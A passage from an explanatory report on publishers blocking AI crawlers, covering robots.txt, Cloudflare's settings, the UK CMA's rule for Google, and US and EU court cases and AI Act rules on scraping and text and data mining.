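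Reuters calls this blocking, but it relies on robots.txt for its list. Alphonse Hardel, who leads its licensing business, acknowledged that the file is not binding but said it "strengthens a message" to come and negotiate. Reuters also uses monitoring tools and server-level enforcement, and it uses the public list as a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping.

Reddit went further in October 2026 by shifting towards logged-in access. A login ties each request to an account that Reddit can limit or close, so scrapers have to create accounts instead of just changing their crawler's name. Logins also hinder people who only want to read.

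### When one crawler serves search and AI

Almost every allowlist includes Googlebot, because few publishers are willing to disappear from Google. But Google uses what Googlebot collects both for ordinary search and for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions on the results page. Google has disputed the claim that it forces publishers to accept both uses, pointing to Google-Extended as an opt-out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers*. But Google-Extended doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode.

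This arrangement gives Google access to more web content than its rivals have. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that Googlebot reached 1.76 times as many distinct web addresses as GPTBot and 3.26 times as many as Bingbot. Some of that gap must reflect how much each company chose to crawl.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would treat Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as training crawlers too, and block them on any site that had chosen to block training. It dropped the plan before the deadline. Operators got a new setting instead, called Disallow AI Training:

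| Training setting | GPTBot | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

Cloudflare moved sites that had already chosen Block to the new setting, according to Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*. An operator who selects Block today without reading the details may disappear from Google's results.

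In *Say it once*, Lee set four conditions for admitting a crawler that serves both purposes. Its operator must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It must show site owners which of their pages it made available for training. It must also show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results. The third condition matters most for auditing because robots.txt doesn't provide a page-by-page report, though the operator still compiles that report.

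Cloudflare has not applied the conditions strictly. It labels Bingbot "Accountable" and admits it, although Rijo reported that Microsoft does not plan to support the robots.txt preference until early 2027. For all three crawlers, as with Google-Extended, a site that refuses training must rely on the company's promise. A company that blocks OpenAI outright but accepts Google's word is responding to Google's hold on search traffic, much as publishers do.

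On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a legally binding requirement on Google, which it had earlier designated as having "strategic market status" in search. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so the rule covers individual bloggers as well as news organisations such as Reuters.

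Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results and let them refuse fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. Google told the CMA that controls for individual pages were feasible but would take nine months to implement, PPC Land reported. Unlike robots.txt, such a requirement makes companies accountable, because the CMA can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking it.

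Publishers still have to opt out, and they told Digiday that the right to do so was barely usable because Google was slow to provide the data they needed to judge the effect of opting out. The requirement also applies only to Google's search services in Britain. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025.

### Who else the gates keep out

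The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and many archivists object that barriers aimed at AI companies also shut out researchers, libraries and small developers. Allowlists make this likely. People Inc. can't have assessed 30,000 crawler names one by one, and a doctoral student's crawler won't be on a publisher's list unless the student asks that publisher to add it.

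Universal charging raises a similar difficulty because it would favour the companies that already hold large collections. At one cent a page, Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would have cost $21.4 million. OpenAI could pay that, but most start-ups and a non-profit that gives its archive away could not. Lee and Becker acknowledged a similar problem with identity, writing that their system of trust might not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

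Archives already crawl far less of the web than Google does. By Cloudflare's count, Googlebot reached about 714 times as many distinct addresses as CCBot and about 1,800 times as many as the Internet Archive's crawler. These figures predate the newest allowlists and reflect crawling budgets more than blocking, but they show that archives' coverage is already so limited that small further losses would leave the record thin.

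Publishers reply that open access has become expensive and is no longer profitable. In June 2025 Cloudflare estimated that Google crawled websites about 14 times for each visitor it sent back, OpenAI 1,700 times and Anthropic 73,000 times. The estimate may miss visitors who arrive from apps, but counting them is very unlikely to close that gap. A year later, bots made 57.4% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, and training crawlers accounted for about half of the bot traffic, PPC Land reported. Hardel said Reuters could save almost as much by serving fewer bots as it pays to block them.

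The reply is convincing about crawlers that make millions of requests for commercial training. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a library, which puts little load on a server and doesn't compete for readers. A publisher could add the Internet Archive to its allowlist with almost no increase in traffic. Some don't because they fear AI companies will use the archive instead, which is reasonable given the history of Common Crawl. A licence that bound anyone who downloads from an archive would address this fear more precisely than blocking the archive, but someone would have to enforce it.

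### Copies on the other side

Publishers who have installed gates don't expect them to stop every scraper. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. told an industry event in May 2026 that "friction is really the goal". Some scrapers use home proxy networks, which route requests through household internet connections to make them look like ordinary readers' traffic. Scrapers have to pay for those networks, and Van Kirk counted each payment and each two-second delay as a gain for publishing. As scraping becomes more expensive, a licence becomes more attractive. Hardel said friction had already helped bring companies into negotiations with Reuters, which has AI licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta.

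Scrapers that get through may resell what they take, which Van Kirk regarded as a separate problem from deciding whether to appear in ChatGPT.

If the example magazine turns on Cloudflare's strictest setting in December 2026, GPTBot, CCBot and Googlebot will all receive a 403, whether or not their operators would have obeyed robots.txt. But the essay will still be in C4, in Common Crawl's archive and on the aggregator's site, where a developer can download it without sending a request that Cloudflare could block.

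## United States courts on ignoring robots.txt

If GPTBot ignored the example magazine's robots.txt file and copied the essay, the magazine could sue OpenAI in an American court, but only under laws that Congress and judges developed for other problems, such as DVD piracy and computer hacking. A publisher that relied on robots.txt alone lost its claim under the piracy law, while a company whose posts sat behind a bot check has got further. Both rulings came early in their cases, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

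### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, prohibits getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. A publisher that sues under it must prove two things. First, the work was protected by a "technological measure that effectively controls access", meaning that people ordinarily could not reach the work without supplying information or completing a process that the copyright owner had authorised. Second, the defendant circumvented that measure, for example by decrypting, bypassing or disabling it.

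The law appeals to companies fighting scrapers because damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and a scraper may make millions of requests.

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag, IGN and dozens of other titles, brought a section 1201 claim against OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot had copied articles from its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He wrote that robots.txt controls access to a page no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can disregard the file without needing a password or a key. Stein added that even if robots.txt were an access control, disregarding it would not be circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. According to Barry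 Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, this was the first court ruling on the question in an AI copyright case.

Ziff Davis asked to amend its claim with new allegations. It said that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file. It also alleged that OpenAI reconfigured GPTBot to bypass robots.txt after employees found that compliance hindered their work. GPTBot's good record on two small test sites doesn't show how it treated Ziff Davis's sites. Stein refused the request three days after his first ruling because the new allegations would not help. Even on Ziff Davis's account, the file stops a crawler only if its developer chooses to obey it.

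That reasoning is hard to fault, since the protocol's specification states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. Ziff Davis's best precedent was *Healthcare Advocates*, a 2007 case from Pennsylvania in which the judge treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein did not follow it because the Internet Archive's own software enforced robots.txt at the time. The Wayback Machine hid its copies of sites that excluded it, so the public could not open the pages.

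Stein's ruling leaves open whether OpenAI acted lawfully. Section 1201 covers circumventing technical protections, and ordinary copyright law separately covers copying the work. Someone who photocopies an entire novel in a public library may infringe the author's copyright without circumventing any such protection. OpenAI did not ask Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's two central claims, that it infringed copyright by training on the articles and by reproducing them in its models' output. Stein also let Ziff Davis pursue several other claims, including one that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from the articles.

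The ruling also leaves open whether robots.txt has any force under other laws. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the section 1201 claim was always a stretch and regretted that the decision depended on that statute's particular wording. When he searched a database of American cases for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion", he got only 17 results.

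### Bot checks in front of search results

Two other cases concern SearchGuard, a stronger barrier that Google launched in January 2025 to keep scrapers out of its search results. When a query comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends a small program for the browser to run. A person's browser runs it without the person noticing, but most automated systems can't run it, so SearchGuard blocks them from the results.

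SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sells data from Google's search results. Google sued it in December 2025. The suit alleges that SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by making automated queries look human and by passing one browser's completed challenge to browsers that never ran the program. Google also complained that SerpApi ignores websites' robots.txt restrictions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results*.

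Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026 because of what SearchGuard protected, not because it was too weak. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. But many search results contain nothing copyrighted, and section 1201 doesn't apply to them, so she dismissed that part of the case permanently. Other results come with a panel that may include pictures Google has licensed. Google had not shown that the owners of those pictures authorised it to protect them with SearchGuard, but she allowed it to try again.

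Google's amended complaint relied on licences from two unnamed companies, an agreement with Reddit, and its own privacy policy. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not quoted the terms of any of the three agreements. It also pointed out that one of Google's two examples of protected content, a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth, was in the public domain.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November. She gave Google until 30 November to amend it again, and the case would end for good if Google did not. Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge had not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

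Reddit has had more success against the same company. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in New York, alleging that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results because Reddit keeps scrapers off its own site. According to Reddit's complaint (2025), SerpApi and the two others got past Google's controls to reach almost three billion pages of results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also said that a test post only Google's crawler could read soon appeared in Perplexity's answers.

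On 31 July 2026 the court allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims to proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can open. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Unlike Google, Reddit described specific terms in their agreement that restricted how Google could use the posts and required it to protect them from unauthorised access. Reddit alleges that Perplexity ran the searches itself, so Perplexity may be liable as well as SerpApi.

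The judge did dismiss one DMCA claim, which concerned tools for defeating controls on copying. SearchGuard controls who can see a page but not what they do with it afterwards. A usage preference such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` doesn't control that either, so a publisher's argument that the signal is a control on copying would probably fail.

The example magazine would be in a stronger position than Google if it put a bot check in front of the essay, because it could show that it owned the copyright or had the freelancer's authority. A crawler that passed the check by posing as a reader would closely resemble SerpApi as Reddit describes it. The outcome is less clear if the magazine blocked GPTBot by name and the crawler came back under another name. Reddit's complaint alleges that SerpApi used fake crawler names along with several other methods, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a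 false name alone is enough. Because the ruling comes from a trial court, other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Hacking laws

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer intentionally and without authorization to obtain information. A company can sue if such access causes it at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. The dispute was between LinkedIn and hiQ, a data company that scraped LinkedIn's public profiles.

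A robots.txt file on a public page probably doesn't change that. The Supreme Court has described authorization under the CFAA in terms of gates that are either up or down, and Goldman thinks Stein's ruling makes it slightly harder to call robots.txt a gate. It is much easier to call a login a gate, which gives Reddit a legal reason as well as a technical one for its move towards logged-in access.

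The Ninth Circuit took up AI agents in August 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity kept letting people use it there and did not have it send a User-Agent label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

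The appeals court threw out that order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accessed Amazon's computers. Smith was also concerned that a ruling for Amazon might expose shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

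The companies behind user-triggered fetchers also argue that they are only acting for a user, so they may well cite this decision. It helps them less than it seems to, because the case was decided on the fact that the requests came from the user's computer, and ChatGPT-User sends its requests from OpenAI's servers. GPTBot doesn't act for a user. Smith also confined the ruling to the CFAA and a similar California law, on the evidence before the court. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

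A site may have a stronger claim under the California law if a scraper bypassed a technical barrier. In September 2025, a federal judge let the celebrity biography site Famous Birthdays pursue a claim against Passes, an influencer-marketing company, because the site alleged that Passes had bypassed technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025).

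### Terms of service and trespass

Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service, but the terms bind only those who have agreed to them. Someone who opens an account and clicks "I agree" usually has. It is much harder to show that OpenAI agreed to terms linked at the bottom of a page that its crawler, GPTBot, fetched. A publisher would have a better argument if it sent OpenAI the terms directly and could prove that the crawling continued afterward.

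The wording of a site's terms also matters. In January 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages on Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

Even a binding contract may not help, because federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, some state-law claims. A claim is preempted if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to control copying. It can survive if it requires proof of something extra. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the articles, because it was in substance a copyright claim. In Reddit's case, the judge likewise dismissed claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but kept a conspiracy claim because an agreement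 to circumvent SearchGuard is something more than copying.

Copyright law can also preempt contract claims. Genius, a song lyrics website, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 Judge William Alsup in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. He reasoned that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

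Forums are especially exposed to this problem. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Reddit can't sue for infringement over most of its pages, and judges may find that copyright law preempts the claims it can bring instead. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco over scraping (Bloomberg Government, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*). That suit relies on contract, trespass and other state-law claims rather than copyright, so preemption is an obvious defence for Anthropic.

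Trespass has become harder to prove since eBay used it against Bidder's Edge in 2000. In 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a dispute over a former employee's mass emails, that an intruder must have damaged a computer system or impaired its working, or threatened to. Copying one essay doesn't meet that test, but slowing a site down with millions of requests might. A publisher can therefore still use trespass against crawlers that overload its servers, the problem robots.txt originally addressed.

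### Fair use

OpenAI's main defence to claims of copyright infringement is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. The owner's refusal is not one of them. In a 1994 case about a rap group that parodied the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after its publisher refused permission, the Supreme Court wrote that a refusal does not count against a use that is otherwise fair. OpenAI can therefore argue that it never needed the magazine's permission, which would make the robots.txt line irrelevant.

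How a developer obtained its copies may matter more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its model Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books and scanning the purchased books were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. With a trial over those copies approaching, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files.

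A publisher could argue that an essay copied in defiance of robots.txt is tainted in the same way as the pirated books in *Bartz*. The comparison is weak for an ordinary public page, because the pirate libraries had no right to distribute the books, while the publisher's own server sent GPTBot the essay. The argument is stronger if the crawler got past a paywall or a bot check, or took the essay from a site that had pirated it. *Bartz* did not test these arguments because it concerned books, not web pages. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's distinction.

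Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, gave less weight to piracy in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, although Meta had downloaded them from pirate libraries. He said the piracy did not automatically decide the case for the authors, who lost mainly because they had little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works. On his approach, the magazine would do better to show that AI-written essays were drawing readers away from it than to show that GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt file.

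The magazine might also argue that lost licence fees are a harm, particularly if it had offered crawlers a price. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that argument. Chhabria called it circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, however, Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

That case also involved an explicit refusal. Ross, a start-up building a legal search tool, asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, and Ross then trained its tool on memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw. In February 2025 Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, mostly because its tool would compete with Westlaw, and did not rest the decision on the refusal. Thomson Reuters had sued in Delaware, and the Third Circuit,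 the federal appeals court that covers the state, ruled against Ross in 2026. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to try its reasoning in AI cases almost immediately. Ross's tool retrieved existing court opinions and did not write new text, so it was more like a rival search product than a chatbot.

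A refusal in robots.txt is more useful against another defence, that the site had given permission by not refusing. Google won with that defence in *Field v. Google*, where the writer knew how to refuse and chose not to. The magazine did refuse GPTBot, so OpenAI could hardly make the same argument. Courts may not treat a site's failure to refuse as permission anyway. In 2013 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, that it had an implied licence to copy Associated Press stories because the websites carrying them had not used robots.txt to keep it out.

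The refusal could also increase the damages OpenAI would owe if it lost. A court can award up to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A log showing that GPTBot read the rule and then took the essay would be evidence that OpenAI knew the magazine objected. OpenAI could respond that it honestly believed its use was fair. The magazine could claim these sums only if it had registered the essay with the US Copyright Office in time, generally before the copying began or within three months of publication.

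## European law gives the opt-out legal force

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets companies mine works that they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. A publisher's refusal can therefore determine whether a company may copy a page. In American courts, a refusal does not count against a company whose use is otherwise fair.

Text and data mining software has to copy a page before searching it for patterns and trends, and copyright normally lets the owner forbid copying. The directive therefore makes two exceptions.

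Anyone can rely on the exception in Article 4, including commercial companies, and they may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception stops applying once the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For content on the public web, the article gives "machine-readable means" as an example. The directive's preamble adds that such means can include a website's terms and conditions. Most sites write those terms for people to read, and courts have disagreed about how to reconcile this with the phrase "machine-readable".

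Article 3 covers universities, libraries, museums and similar bodies that mine text and data for scientific research. Rightholders can't opt out of it, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. A research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public interest that the state recognises. A company that controls the organisation can't have preferential access to the results.

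### The same refusal to a start-up and a university

Suppose the example magazine is based in Dublin and owns the copyright in its essay. It changes its robots.txt file to refuse every crawler except Googlebot and Bingbot, and a court would accept the file as a valid reservation of rights. A start-up in Paris wants to train a model to sell, and a university in Leiden wants to train one to study metaphor. Both would copy the essay within the EU.

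| The magazine's choice | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | May copy the essay | May copy the essay |
| Refusal in robots.txt | Needs a licence | May copy the essay |
| Paywall | Needs a subscription, and a licence if the refusal stands | Needs a subscription |

If the start-up copies the essay after the refusal, the magazine can sue for ordinary copyright infringement. It doesn't have to prove that the start-up broke a digital lock, as Ziff Davis had to under the American piracy law. For the university, the same line in robots.txt is still a request with no legal force.

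The university can't pass this freedom on. If it gives the start-up its copy of the essay, Article 3 doesn't cover the further copies the start-up makes when it trains its model.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In the leading German case on these rules, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the image list LAION-5B. In 2021 LAION's software had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption.

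The agency's terms of service barred "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" from the site, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* records. The clause also appeared in the website's source code, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. It was written in ordinary English and included no code for crawlers to follow.

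The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because the research exception covered LAION, and rightsholders can't opt out of that exception. The judges also discussed the agency's clause and were inclined to treat ordinary language as machine-readable. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* describes the opposite view as the prevailing one. The judges saw a contradiction in letting developers use the mining exception to build software that understands text without expecting them to use such software to read an opt-out. A lawyer pointed out to Law360 that these remarks didn't affect the outcome.

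The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It also applied the research exception because, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*, LAION had no commercial purpose and there was no evidence that a private company controlled it or had privileged access to its dataset. But the appeal court held that LAION could also rely on the general exception, because the agency's reservation was invalid.

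The clause failed only because of its format. It didn't mention text and data mining, but the court thought its general ban on automated access was broad enough to cover that. The court also accepted that Kneschke could rely on a reservation made by the agency that marketed his picture, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. This may help a freelancer whose magazine refuses crawlers on her behalf. But software must be able to interpret and act on a machine-readable reservation automatically, and Kneschke had not shown that it could do this with the agency's clause in 2021.

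The lower court's argument is attractive because a company that sells software for reviewing contracts can hardly claim that it can't read a written opt-out. But a crawler would also have to find the terms for millions of sites, in many languages, and work out whether a ban on "bots" covers its purpose. The appeal court's approach spares developers that work but leaves the burden on people like Kneschke, who didn't write the agency's terms or choose their format. It also depends on the technology of 2021, so a court could reach a different result about a picture copied in 2026.

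Kneschke has appealed to Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*). Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending there.

Other national courts have set different standards, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a policy publicly available on the website. Neither case involved AI training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the Hamburg appeal the first substantive ruling on machine-readable reservations in an AI context.

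The Amsterdam case also showed the risk of refusing crawlers one at a time. The publishers had refused several AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, but the court did not treat this as a reservation against HowardsHome, the news-monitoring company they were suing. By that reasoning, the example magazine's original file, which named only GPTBot and ClaudeBot, would not have reserved the essay against the Paris start-up. It is also uncertain whether the magazine's refusal protects a copy of the essay on an aggregator's site that admits every crawler, because the directive refers to reserving the use of a work, while robots.txt lists crawlers and addresses.

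A rightholder can win without a valid reservation if a model has stored the work closely enough to repeat it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* reports that the court accepted that the mining exception generally covers mining for AI training. But the court held that the exception didn't cover lyrics the models had memorised.

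### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which can settle such differences between national courts, has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred four questions of EU law to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

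Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the Court not answer the training questions. According to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, but Szpunar did not regard training as an online use. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

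*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar set two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they can't use obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. They must also respect reservations. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a common way to make a reservation and named Google-Extended. He thought terms of service could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

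If the judges agree, Google's promise to honor Google-Extended will have legal force. Google would infringe copyright if it copied pages in the EU for training after their owner had validly refused through that token. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases, so developers and publishers can't rely on them as settled law.

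The questions about Gemini's answers are more likely to produce a ruling. The example given by Like Company was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a 25-metre pool and critics of the project, neither of which was in the article.

Szpunar thinks grounding can infringe the publisher's right in two situations: when the chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall, and when its answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts themselves remain free to use. According to Rijo, the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe under this test. The first situation depends on an effective technical measure, so a publisher that blocks crawlers at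 the server is probably better protected against grounding than one that relies on robots.txt.

Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly consent to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar disagreed because the same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot, so refusing them in robots.txt "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). An American court in *Field v. Google* had treated a similar failure to object as permission, but Field could have refused the stored copies and still kept his pages in Google's results.

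Schrepel, who studies competition law, pointed out that this passage undermines a later one, in which Szpunar concluded that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. A publisher that refuses Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another site. The criticism is persuasive about Google but applies less to OpenAI, because a publisher can refuse OpenAI's crawlers and still appear in Google's results.

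### Training outside the EU

Most of the largest developers are American, and copyright law is territorial. If OpenAI copies the essay onto a server in Virginia, American law governs the copying, and fair use may excuse it. The EU's AI Act addresses this by regulating who may offer a model in Europe.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must in particular "identify and comply with" reservations of rights under Article 4 of the copyright directive, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Providers of open-source models have the same duty.

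The Act's preamble extends this duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The drafters wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules. A preamble guides judges but can't create a duty by itself, and Article 53 doesn't mention where training takes place. An American developer could therefore argue that rightholders have no rights under EU law to reserve against copying in Virginia. The counterargument is that the EU can set conditions for selling a model, as it does for cars built abroad.

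The Act doesn't give the magazine a copyright claim over the Virginia copy. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, checks whether a provider has a suitable policy and follows it. According to the preamble, it should not examine the training data work by work. The AI Office might act against a provider that repeatedly ignores refusals, but it is unlikely to investigate the copying of a single essay.

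The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Wolters Kluwer notes that LAION is outside these rules because it made a dataset and did not provide the models that others trained on it.

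Providers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines don't require them to retrain those models where retraining is impossible or disproportionate. The magazine's late refusal therefore probably won't remove the essay from an older model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify what a copyright policy must contain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the details. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

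Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them or if they are technically workable and rightholders widely use them. They agree not to bypass paywalls or other effective barriers and to keep their crawlers away from websites that authorities have identified as persistent pirates. Each company must name a contact for rightholders and accept complaints.

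Signatories that also run a search engine are encouraged to make sure that a site's refusal of AI training doesn't hurt its search listing. This is weaker than the binding rule Google faces in Britain.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the code. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. The large Chinese developers had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show the AI Office by other means that they do.

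For signatories, the code gives a robots.txt refusal some weight even when the crawler operates from the United States. But the promise covers only crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has someone run for it, which leaves a large gap for datasets that somebody else compiled. A March 2025 draft would have had companies make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind such datasets had followed robots.txt, but the final version dropped this. Article 53 is broader because it does not limit reservations to a company's own crawling. A signatory that trains on Common Crawl's archive without checking for refusals may therefore keep the code's promise and still break the law.

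The code's promise also mostly excludes user-triggered fetchers, because it concerns crawling to collect training data. OpenAI could therefore comply with the code by having GPTBot follow robots.txt, even if ChatGPT-User ignores it.

### Which protocols should count

Crawler developers need to know which of the many competing signals they have to check. The IPTC counts at least ten ways for publishers to refuse AI training, and its current advice to publishers lists thirteen techniques for opting out of data mining. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of generally agreed protocols that the code's signatories would follow.

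Robots.txt is the obvious protocol to include, but an opt-out embedded in the image file would suit a photographer better. The Commission therefore has reason to include several protocols, and under the code, it should consider the needs of different cultural sectors.

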